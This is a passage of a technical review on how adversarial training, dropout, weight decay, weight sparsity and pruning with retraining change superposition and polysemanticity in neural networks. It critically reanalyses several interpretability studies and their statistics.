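The paper gives the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, but a standard ResNet-18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512. The stated widths are those of ResNet-50. Stevinson and colleagues give a final width of 512 for ResNet-18 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. Either the widths are a mistake or the networks were not ResNet-18s. Which is true affects how scarce capacity was, but not the comparison between robustness levels. The final stage has about half a dimension per class if it is 512 wide, and about two if it is 2,048 wide.

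The lower error could have causes other than less superposition, such as fewer features being active at once. In SAEs without a fixed limit on active latents, clean images activated 126 latents on average in the last stage, about four times the largest limit in the comparison. With limits this low, a fall in the number of active features would lower the error even if superposition stayed the same. Gorton and Lewis do not report how many latents were active at each level of robustness.

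Adversarial training may also concentrate activations in fewer directions. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) tested this in a language model by training one copy of GPT-2 Small on ordinary text and others on a mixture of ordinary text and text whose word embeddings an attacker had perturbed. The SAE's error was 2.65% lower for the most robust copy than for the copy trained on ordinary text, with the same number of latents and the same sparsity. But the variance of the robust copy's activations was also more concentrated in the leading directions, which alone could explain the lower error. This concentration increased with the strength of the adversarial training.

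Gorton and Lewis also measured how attacks affect the number of active latents. A multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351 in the last stage and from 73 to 101 in the stage before it. A one-step attack raised the last stage's average only to 128. Gorton and Lewis had expected an increase, because interference should let an attacker activate unrelated features. However, an SAE trained on clean images may need more latents for any unusual input, and they report no comparison with random noise of the same size.

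### Effective features in smaller classifiers

Bereska and colleagues varied both the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. Their images were handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Single-layer networks had 8 to 512 hidden neurons or 8 to 64 filters, and ResNet-18 ranged from a quarter of its normal width to double. They report training with attack sizes of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, measured as the largest change to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

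| Setting | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Up to 2 times the baseline |
| Three classes | Above the baseline at attack size 0.1, often below it at 0.3 |
| Ten classes | Up to 60% below the baseline |
| One layer, 8 neurons or filters | Below the baseline on every task |
| One layer, 512 neurons or 64 filters | Above the baseline, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18, earliest layers | Up to 50% below the baseline |
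| ResNet-18, last two stages | Up to 4 times the baseline |
| ResNet-18 at a quarter of its width, last two stages | No growth |

They describe two regimes. In the abundance regime, the task is easy or the network is large, and adversarial training adds effective features. In the scarcity regime, the task is hard or the network is small, and adversarial training removes them.

ResNet-18 showed both patterns, in different layers. Bereska and colleagues suggest that early layers process simple image statistics that attackers can easily exploit with small perturbations, while late layers encode meaning and can safely add features. An older study, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), found that the dimensionality of early layers predicts how vulnerable two small ResNets are to worst-case perturbations. But the first layer lost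 the most features in the MLPs, while the second did in the CNNs, and Bereska and colleagues have no explanation for the difference.

### How strong the statistics are

To summarize each condition, Bereska and colleagues fitted a straight line to the number of effective features at different attack sizes, then divided its slope by the baseline count. A normalized slope of −2, for example, means a loss of 60% of the effective features at an attack size of 0.3.

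Slopes were lower for harder tasks, falling by 0.745 (standard error 0.122) with each step from 2 classes to 3, 5 and 10. At an attack size of 0.3, the three steps together make a difference of about 67% of the baseline count. Width had a smaller, opposite effect in single-layer networks, where going from 8 neurons to 512 raised the count at that attack size by about 27% of the baseline.

Both effects are many times their standard errors, but those standard errors are probably too small. Bereska and colleagues pooled measurements on clean and attacked images to gain statistical power, but two measurements on the same network are not independent. Pooling also mixes changes in the network with changes in its inputs. If attacks activate extra latents, as Gorton and Lewis found, the count for attacked images could rise even if the network had not changed.

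A straight line is also a poor summary when the count rises and then falls, as it did with three classes. Bereska and colleagues report these inverted-U curves as unexplained. In their experiments, MLPs sometimes had fewer effective features with two classes than with three, and the MLP results were statistically weaker (p ≈ 0.09) than the CNN results (p < 0.02).

The evidence that image difficulty matters independently of the number of classes is borderline. Slopes averaged 1.467 lower for Fashion-MNIST than for MNIST (p = 0.047). The paper gives an uncertainty of 0.156 for this difference, which would imply a t-statistic of −9.4, but it reports −2.4. The reported t-statistic, p-value and effect size are all consistent with an uncertainty of about 0.61.

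The ResNet-18 result looks much stronger, with a t-statistic of 15.7 and 93% of the variance explained, but the fit has only four points, one for each width. An unweighted regression with the same number of points and variance explained would have a t-statistic of about 5 and a p-value of about 0.04. The paper weights points by their precision, which may account for its higher t-statistic.

The size of the ResNet-18 slopes is also puzzling. At double width the slope was close to 80, so an attack size of 0.3 would mean 25 times as many effective features as the baseline, but the paper describes at most fourfold growth in any layer. The listed training settings also cannot produce attacks that large, since ten steps of 2/255 move a pixel by at most 0.08. The slopes would make sense if the CIFAR-10 attacks went up to about 8/255, a common limit for that dataset, because a slope of 80 would then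 mean growth to about 3.5 times the baseline.

The slope for a whole network is an average over its layers, weighted by parameter count. In a standard ResNet-18, the last two stages hold about 94% of the convolutional parameters. The growth reported for wide ResNets therefore comes almost entirely from the stages where features increased, and the losses in early layers have little effect on the average. An unweighted average would show less growth.

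### More features without denser packing

Bereska and colleagues report the image results relative to ordinary training, not as effective features per neuron, so a rise does not show that a layer was in superposition. But each SAE had four latents per neuron, and the effective count cannot exceed the number of latents. A layer whose count quadrupled must therefore have started with at most one effective feature per neuron. By this measure, it was not in superposition before adversarial training, and it may not have been afterwards.

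Classifiers with few classes can leave much of a late layer unused. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384 dimensions on CIFAR-10. Between 6 and 29 directions explained 95% of the variance in their activations, and models trained with higher weight decay (a penalty on large weights) needed fewer. If adversarial training makes a network use more of its dimensions, the number of effective features can increase while the overlaps between them stay the same or shrink.

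The rule of thumb from the toy models would explain both regimes. Under this rule, a layer represents all the features that are useful for the task, up to a maximum number per dimension, beyond which the interference outweighs the benefit of another feature. Adversarial training makes interference more harmful, which lowers the maximum, but it may also make new features useful. Suppose it raises the number of useful features from 60 to 80 and lowers the maximum from 3 per dimension to 2. A layer with 100 dimensions then goes from 60 features to 80, still fewer than one per dimension. A layer with 10 dimensions goes from 30 features to 20.

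Scarce capacity was therefore associated with fewer effective features. Each comparison kept the number of neurons fixed, so when the effective feature count fell, the number of effective features per neuron fell too. Bereska and colleagues write that networks in the scarcity regime "compress further", but superposition decreases by their own measure. It would have increased if crowded networks had kept their old features and added new ones for robustness.

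If interference makes networks vulnerable, it is unclear how a network in the abundance regime can become more robust while gaining features. One answer is that attacks can exploit other weaknesses. When Stevinson and colleagues widened the layer before a vision transformer's output from 2 dimensions to 10, they removed most of the interference at the output, and the average overlap between the ten class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rose from 58% to 89%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, perhaps because attacks could still exploit earlier layers.

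### Whether the two results are compatible

ImageNet is a hard task for a network as small as ResNet-18 because it has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and they differ in finer details, such as a dog's breed. Bereska and colleagues would therefore predict that adversarial training reduces the number of effective features, which fits the better reconstruction that Gorton and Lewis found. If this is right, the studies disagree only because one of them tested a single regime.

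This explanation is plausible but extrapolates a long way. Bereska and colleagues tested at most ten classes, and even there ResNet-18 gained features in its late stages at normal width. ImageNet's extra classes would have to make those stages lose features instead. The explanation would be less convincing if the ImageNet networks were as wide as the paper states, because the last stage would then have more dimensions than classes.

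The attacks were also weaker on ImageNet than on MNIST. A perturbation of length 5 on ImageNet averages about 0.013 per value, while the MNIST attacks could change every pixel by 0.1 to 0.3. Weak attacks sometimes added features where strong ones removed them, so attack strength could matter as much as task difficulty.

The proxies could also give different results for a single network. If adversarial training made fewer features active on each image but used all of them equally often overall, reconstruction would improve while the effective count stayed the same. Neither study applied the other's measure to its own networks. Counting effective features at each stage of the robust ImageNet networks would test the explanation directly. The explanation predicts that the count falls in the late stages, where it grew in the CIFAR-10 networks.

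*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that two adversarial training methods lowered another measure of network complexity, "effective dimensionality", by 23% to 30% in ResNet-18 and in a wider network, WRN-28. This measure describes a whole model and does not count features, so it cannot show which of the two studies is right.

### Whether robust networks are easier to read

Engstrom and others reported in 2019 that people find the representations of adversarially trained image networks easier to understand. Gorton and Lewis attribute this to reduced superposition, which would let each neuron represent a single concept. If that were the whole explanation, networks that gain features should not become more readable. Bereska and colleagues therefore suggest that robust networks may replace obscure shortcut features with ones closer to human concepts, or that readability may improve only in the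 scarcity regime. They did not measure readability, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested the readability of 84 units (mostly channels) from each of nine networks, including an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one. Human participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that weakly activated it, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would score 50%.

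People did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one when the example images were synthetic, generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. When the examples were natural photographs, scores were around 80% for all the networks, and most differences between them were not significant. Photographs also helped much more than synthetic images, even for the robust network.

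This suggests that part of the apparent gain in readability comes from the method of generating images. The method starts from an image and repeatedly changes its pixels to raise the unit's activation. In an ordinary network, this tends to produce noise-like adversarial patterns, which a robust network largely resists. The generated images can therefore become clearer even if each unit responds to as many concepts as before. If robust units had become much less polysemantic, we would expect a clear advantage with photographs too. But the photograph test could have missed a moderate difference, because it used the photographs that activated each unit most and least, and scores fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues made the choice harder.

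The test also concerns single units, which can stay polysemantic even when superposition falls. SAE latents avoid this problem. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested how interpretable they are by asking people to predict where in a new image a latent would be active and to describe what it represents. In six vision transformers, latents from general-purpose models such as CLIP and DINOv2 were consistently harder to interpret than those from supervised classifiers of the same size. Interpretability did not correlate with performance on any benchmark examined. Repeating this human evaluation on ordinary and robust versions of one network would show whether the SAEs' lower reconstruction error comes with latents that people understand better.

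Some evidence suggests a link in the opposite direction, from monosemantic features to robustness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, found that models using monosemantic features performed better than models using polysemantic ones on noisy inputs, noisy labels, few training examples and unfamiliar data. These tests do not involve an attacker searching for the worst perturbation, so they do not show that adversarial training makes features monosemantic.

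Elimadi tested whether a more easily reconstructed network is also easier to reverse-engineer, again in GPT-2 Small. The models had to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" with the right name. Both the ordinary and the robust model were over 99% accurate. At the relevant words, 1,196 SAE latents were active in the robust model and 1,612 in the ordinary one.

Elimadi then looked for each model's circuit, a set of internal connections that reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the network receives misleading inputs. Faithfulness is the share of the original performance that the circuit restores.

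| Faithfulness required | Connections in the ordinary model | Connections in the robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ratios are approximate because the search tried only certain circuit sizes. The robust model needed far fewer connections than the ordinary model to account for nearly all of the behaviour, as did the other robust versions that met Elimadi's criteria. The ordinary model needed fewer for a rough account, even though its activations were harder to reconstruct and more of its latents were active.

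## Networks trained under dropout, narrow layers or few weights

Adversarial training penalizes interference more heavily but leaves the network the same size. Developers can also limit a network's capacity directly during training by switching off neurons at random, narrowing the layers, shrinking the weights or forcing most weights to be zero. Few developers do this for safety, but the results show how networks behave when capacity is limited from the start.

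### Dropout

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* measured effective features in small networks trained with dropout rates from 0 to 90%. Each network had one hidden layer of 16 to 128 neurons and learned three tasks at once. An input contained 12 bits, four for each task, and three numbers that indicated which task was active. The network had to tell whether the number of ones among the active task's four bits was odd or even.

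The number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%, as dropout increased. Narrow networks lost more than wide ones. Accuracy also fell, so some of the missing features may belong to parts of the task that the networks never learned.

In Marshall and Kirchner's theory, dropout also makes neurons more polysemantic, because it spreads each feature over several of them. Bereska and colleagues suggest that this redundancy uses up room that other features would need.

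For example, suppose a layer has four neurons, and dropout switches off half of them at random and doubles the activations of the rest to compensate. The features are all at right angles to each other and present with strength 1. The last column shows the total squared error that dropout adds to the features' readouts.

| Features stored in four neurons | Features per dimension | Features per neuron in use | Error from dropout |
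|---|---|---|---|
| Four, each on its own neuron | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Four, each on all four neurons | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Two, each on its own neuron | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Two, each on all four neurons | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

Spreading the features out reduces the error only if the layer stores fewer features than it has neurons, because some of the noise then falls in directions that no readout uses. A network that moved from the first row to the last would have half as many features per dimension and twice as many concepts per neuron.

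Bereska and colleagues did not measure how many concepts each neuron responded to, so they have not tested this explanation. They describe both the dropout results and the compression results below as preliminary.

### Narrow layers and dense features

Bereska and colleagues also narrowed transformers that reverse or sort sequences of up to five symbols, drawn from a vocabulary of five. They built some of these transformers with Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights, and trained others from scratch. They then trained a projection to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions while keeping the activations and outputs close to the originals.

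The compiled reversal network had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, or about 0.3 per dimension. Narrowing the network raised this ratio to 1 by removing unneeded dimensions, while the number of features stayed the same. Below about 12 dimensions, the number of effective features fell along with the width, and eventually performance collapsed. Sorting followed the same pattern with about 10 features. The ratio never rose above 1, so by this measure neither task produced superposition.

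Bereska and colleagues think the likely reason is that the features are dense, which removes the advantage of sharing dimensions. A network that sorts a sequence needs information about several symbols and positions on every input, so features that shared dimensions would keep interfering with each other.

Feature density is a plausible but incomplete explanation. If the five symbols are equally common, a feature for one symbol in one position is present about 20% of the time. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues used superposition at that sparsity, storing four features in two dimensions. Repeating the experiment with a larger vocabulary would make each symbol rarer and test whether density is the cause.

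Natural language has many more rare features. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer language models on simple children's stories and varied the number of neurons in each MLP layer (the part of a transformer block that has neurons in the strict sense). In some models, only a fixed number of neurons could be active at once. To score a neuron, they had GPT-4o-mini describe it from the passages that activated it most, then use the description to predict which other passages would activate it. Guessing would score 0.5.

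| Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | None | 0.565 |
| 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Neurons in narrower layers were somewhat harder to describe, but limiting how many neurons could be active mattered more than width. The researchers then trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons.

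That figure measures concepts per neuron and is much higher than the number of features per dimension. For example, a dense layer of 1,024 neurons that kept all 8,192 features would have eight per dimension. If each neuron responded to 150 features, about 19 neurons would respond to each feature on average.

### Weight decay

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, weight decay controls the amount of superposition in toy models with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. At each training step, on top of the usual update, each feature's arrow Wᵢ changes by

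−ηγWᵢ

where η is the learning rate and γ is the strength of the decay. The researchers also tried negative values of γ, for which they used a different rule that pushes every arrow towards length one.

With negative or small γ, the models represented nearly all of the features, at least ten per dimension. With large γ, they represented only the most common features, roughly one per dimension. This pattern held whether feature frequencies were nearly equal or very uneven. Weight decay can therefore change superposition even when the data and layer width stay the same.

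Rare features disappear first because training does less to keep their arrows long. Consider a single feature with its own dimension, present with probability p and with a strength between 0 and 2, as in these models. Under plain gradient descent, the squared length of its arrow settles at

1 − 3γ/(16p)

At γ = 0.1, a feature present on 10% of inputs keeps 81% of its squared length, and a feature present on less than about 1.9% of inputs vanishes. The experiments used a different optimizer, which rescales the gradients, so the actual thresholds would differ.

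Suppressing superposition can worsen performance. Toy models with strong superposition had a lower loss than toy models of the same width with weak superposition. The researchers therefore suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller language models can match larger ones, but this would make those models harder to interpret.

They expect weight decay to suppress superposition in language models too, but did not test this. Treating each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature, they found strong superposition in the output layers of four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, so ordinary amounts of weight decay evidently do not remove it.

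Weight decay could also increase superposition in some networks. In the vision transformers that Stevinson and colleagues trained, stronger weight decay left the activations in fewer directions. If such a network kept all its features, they would be more crowded. Either way, a study that compares a model before and after safety training should check whether the fine-tuning used a different weight decay, since that alone might change superposition.

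### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the number of connections instead of the number of dimensions. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share of weights allowed to be nonzero started at 100% and fell over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. In most parts of the network, they also let through only the largest quarter of the activations.

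To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to keep track of whether a variable is a set or a string. In a third, it has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested.

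For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. It removed individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to the residual stream by fixing each at its average activation over the training data. The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights that connect its remaining parts.

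Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Removing only the circuit badly damaged the sparse model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has just nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

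Understanding the circuit for nested lists also helped the team predict errors. The circuit averages a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Sparsity makes the models less capable, but size can partly compensate.

| Change | Loss on ordinary code | Circuits |
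|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | Higher | Smaller |
| Larger model, same number of nonzero weights | Lower | Smaller |
| More training text | Lower | Usually larger |

Adding width without adding nonzero weights allows more possible arrangements of connections and leaves fewer connections per neuron. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, partly because today's chips are built for dense matrices. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues still call it challenging to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

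One way around this drawback is to use a sparse model to study a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

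### Why limiting connections differs from limiting dimensions

A narrow layer encourages features to overlap, but limiting the number of weights often has the opposite effect, because spreading a feature across more channels (axes of the residual stream) takes more weights. Suppose two neurons write a feature to the residual stream and three others read it. This takes five weights if the feature occupies one channel and fifty if it occupies ten.

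The table compares three ways to store five features. The weights are the entries of the toy model's matrix W.

| Arrangement of five features | Dimensions | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 2 | 9 or 10 |
| Two antipodal pairs and one feature alone | 3 | 5 |
| One dimension each | 5 | 5 |

The pentagon is the only one of these arrangements that fits in two dimensions, so it suits a network with few dimensions and no limit on weights. It also uses the most weights, which makes it the least suitable when weights are limited and dimensions are not. But an antipodal pair needs no more weights than two separate features do, so a limit on weights would not rule it out. The network would also need to be wide enough that features don't have to share dimensions. This may be one reason larger sparse models have cleaner circuits.

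In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, the paper's first author, distinguishes features that are rarely active from features that have few connections to one another. A model's features can be rarely active and still have many connections. Gao sees the main advantage of weight sparsity as the absence of "interference weights", connections that exist only because the features' directions overlap.

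Gao and colleagues report that concepts in their models are often still spread over several parts that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful, or that their models are still too narrow. They do not measure features per dimension, and small circuits do not prove that superposition is gone.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

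A circuit is faithful if it works the same way as the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on short stories. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third task, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. The models did not all have the same number of nonzero weights, so this is only a rough replication.

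Drori then found several signs that pruning can build a circuit the model does not use. In one test, the task was to continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and with "is" after a man's. The full model would not be expected to do this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The nonsense task did need a larger circuit than choosing "he" or "she" correctly, which took about 10 parts.

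Some parts also changed their role. One unit distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. In another circuit, an attention head that normally focuses on the name in a sentence gave every word equal weight. The circuit still worked because the remaining parts carried information only about names.

The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first person's gender. Drori pruned only on sentences about two people of different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was not relying on that shortcut, since it gave the correct pronoun for 81% of sentences with two people of the same gender. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced a circuit that almost always failed on those sentences.

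Drori set removed parts to zero, which may explain some of the problem. This gave smaller circuits than fixing them at their averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori acknowledges that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 parts for the simple pronoun task. One commenter on the post was surprised, having generally found that averages gave smaller circuits.

Another commenter proposed a stricter test. After the researcher chooses which parts to keep, an adversary decides which of the others to remove, trying to make the loss as high as possible. This would expose circuits that work only because the removed parts happened to cancel out.

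Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, not necessarily weight-sparse training. The criticism still weakens the main comparison, because if pruning can assemble a circuit that the model does not use, the 16-fold difference may partly reflect how easily it can do so in a sparse model. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits would fail a stricter test, in which the removed parts take random values from other inputs.

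It is also hard to tell whether a sparse model works like a dense one. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with up to 90% of their weights at zero to predict steps in simple logical proofs. They compared circuits from a dense model with those from one with 75% of its weights at zero. The circuits had little in common when compared by groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than chance, but overlapped much more when compared by attention heads. However, many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random.

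### Testing individual weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied one weight at a time, which avoided the pruning algorithm, and used general text instead of a single task. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

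To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%, and the rule applied to at most half of the text. They counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its rule kept passing on ten samples of new text.

| Model | Robustly interpretable share of nonzero weights |
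|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. The sparse model's share was about six times the other model's. Circuit pruning cannot explain this difference, so the difference is better evidence than circuit size that weight sparsity makes a model easier to interpret.

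The rules show when a weight matters but not what it computes. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate rules, including rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. A label such as "detects numbers" would leave out these distinctions.

Even in the best case, no rule passed for about 85% of the nonzero weights. Some of these weights may still have a clear role, because the rules could refer only to nearby words, not to meaning or the structure of a longer passage.

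## Networks retrained after parts are removed

Dropout, narrow layers and weight sparsity limit a network's capacity while it is learning, whereas pruning followed by retraining reduces the capacity of a network that has already learned its features. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) removed half of the neurons from small language models and retrained the models until performance recovered. They concluded that the surviving neurons had become polysemantic, blending their old concepts with the removed one.

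### Removing half of the neurons

Lo and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 to label the names of people, places, organizations and other entities in news text. They ranked each model's neurons by how much their average activation differed between location names and other words. Then they set the weights of the top half to zero and fine-tuned the model again on the same task. The table shows F1 scores for all kinds of names.

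| Stage | DistilBERT, location neurons removed | DistilGPT2, location neurons removed | DistilGPT2, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

After parts of it were removed, DistilBERT almost stopped recognising names, but it regained most of its ability in two epochs of retraining (passes through the training data). In one run, its F1 score on location names fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and recovered to 0.941.

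The English training set contains more than 7,000 labelled location names, so retraining taught the model the concept again, which makes the quick recovery less surprising. A developer who had removed dangerous knowledge would also worry that it might return after training on something unrelated, but Lo and colleagues did not test this.

Pruning also damaged much more than the targeted concept. DistilBERT's F1 on all names fell to 0.034 without the neurons most tied to location names, and to 0.037 without those most tied to people's names. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more damage than removing location neurons. Lo and colleagues report no random baseline for DistilBERT, so its low scores may simply reflect the loss of half its neurons.

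### Where the concept went

Lo and colleagues report that the representation of location names moved from late layers to earlier ones. They count a neuron as salient if it is in the top half of the ranking. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of salient neurons fell from 22% before pruning to 9% after retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%.

Much of this shift follows from which neurons survived. Pruning removed the salient neurons, so the late layers lost the most. If each of the seven layers had 768 neurons, the last layer lost 77% of them and layer 4 lost 47%. The third column of the table shows how the surviving neurons would be distributed across layers under that assumption.

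| DistilBERT layers | Share of salient neurons before pruning | Share of all surviving neurons | Share of salient neurons after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 34% | 52% | 39% |
| 3 | 11% | 17% | 16% |
| 4 | 14% | 15% | 20% |
| 5 | 19% | 10% | 16% |
| 6 | 22% | 6% | 9% |

After retraining, a surviving neuron in the last three layers was still about twice as likely to be salient as one in the first three. Lo and colleagues note in an appendix that the most salient neurons are still in the later layers.

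The DistilGPT2 results are inconsistent. The paper's tables for random pruning and concept pruning both start from the unpruned model, but the last layer has 7% of the salient neurons before pruning in the first table and 26% in the second.

The columns of the second table are probably swapped. The percentages labeled as before pruning are all multiples of 1/1,300, and those labeled as after retraining are multiples of 1/2,700, which suggests totals of 1,300 and 2,700 salient neurons. The unpruned model should have the larger total, as it does in the first table. If the columns are swapped, the last layer's share of salient neurons rose from 8% to 26%. It also rose in GPT-2, from 0.8% to 11.2%, the highest share of any layer.

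Lo and colleagues also found that average saliency rose in the middle layers. But saliency is a neuron's rank among all the neurons in a model, and silenced neurons presumably fall to the bottom. The remaining neurons would then move up even if they had not changed.

### The example of neuron 4148

The main example of blending is neuron 4148 in layer 5 of DistilBERT. Lo and colleagues recorded the five words that activated it most at each stage.

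| Stage | Most activating words |
|---|---|
| Before pruning | 1970, Bronze, Administrative, Thoroughbred, Egyptian |
| After 2 epochs | Palestinian, Maltese, Egyptian, Venezuelan, Damascus |
| After 4 epochs | Maltese, Palestinian, Nuremberg, Egyptian, Nordic |
| After 6 epochs | Maltese, Nuremberg, Malaysian, Nordic, Palestinian |
| After 8 epochs | Maltese, Malaysian, Bronze, Egyptian, Nordic |

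Lo and colleagues assign "Bronze" and "Egyptian" to the old concept and the other words in the last row to the new one. On this reading, the neuron responds to both concepts after eight epochs.

The same lists could also show the neuron becoming *less* polysemantic. Before pruning, its top words had little in common. After retraining, four of the five refer to nationalities or regions, and "Egyptian" fits that group at least as well as the old one. Only "Bronze" clearly belongs to something else, and it did not appear in the lists after two, four or six epochs.

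Other neurons seem to have replaced their old concept instead of adding a new one. Lo and colleagues list the five neurons most tied to location names after two epochs of retraining. None kept any of its five original top words. One neuron's top words changed from surnames such as Wilcox and Peterson to words such as Congo and Delhi.

A neuron for people's names is better evidence of blending. Before pruning, its top words included "exist" and "investment". After eight epochs of retraining, they included "exist", "Hoover" and "Spencer". But the top five words are a very small sample of what a neuron responds to, and an old concept could drop out of them while still activating the neuron strongly.

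### What the experiment did not count

Lo and colleagues measured how similar a neuron's concepts were before and after retraining. They averaged the word embeddings of the neuron's top five words at each point, then took the cosine between the two averages. They treated a score above 0.5 as a sign that the old and new concepts were related. They did not count polysemantic neurons before and after retraining, which they would have to do to show that retraining increases polysemanticity.

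A similarity score cannot show whether a neuron gained a concept or lost one. Suppose a neuron's top five words are all animals at first, and later three are animals and two are places. If all animal words share one vector and all place words share another at right angles to it, the score is 3/√13, or 0.83. The score is the same if the neuron starts with the mixture and ends with only animals. A neuron with the same mixture before and after scores 1, even though it is polysemantic both times.

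After Lo and colleagues removed the neurons for people's names from DistilBERT and retrained it for eight epochs, the average similarity score was 0.93 in the first layer but only 0.04 in the last, where the concept was most salient and blending should have been strongest. They acknowledge that the relationship between a neuron's old concept and the one it relearns is unclear.

Many neurons respond to several concepts even without pruning, so it matters to count them before pruning. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) used a dataset of film reviews with two classes and selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that activated most for each class. The two groups overlapped by more than 60%, compared with the 30% expected by chance.

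Two papers offer better measures of polysemanticity. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) splits the examples that most activate a neuron into two clusters and scores the neuron as more polysemantic the more the clusters differ in meaning. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, also look for distinct clusters, but calibrate the result against what chance would produce. Applying either measure before and after retraining would test the claim much more directly.

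Measures based on words would need a correction for words with several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* finds that such a correction removes 6.5% to 10.4% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in GPT-2, depending on the layers included. Lo and colleagues also encountered this problem with some neurons in the middle layers that responded to "Quincy", which is both a city and a personal name.

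They also use "neuron" in an unusual sense. Their neuron numbers are consistent with 768 units per layer, which is the width of each layer's output. Neurons in the strict sense are in GPT-2's MLP layers, which have 3,072 each. There is less reason to expect an axis of a layer's output to match a single concept than an MLP neuron, so finding several concepts on one axis is weaker evidence of crowding.

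Frankle and Bau counted the interpretable units in an image network, ResNet-50, before and after pruning in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019). They repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights and retrained the network. They compared the image regions that activated each unit with regions that people had labelled with concepts. A unit counted as interpretable if the overlap between the two regions was more than 5% of their combined area.

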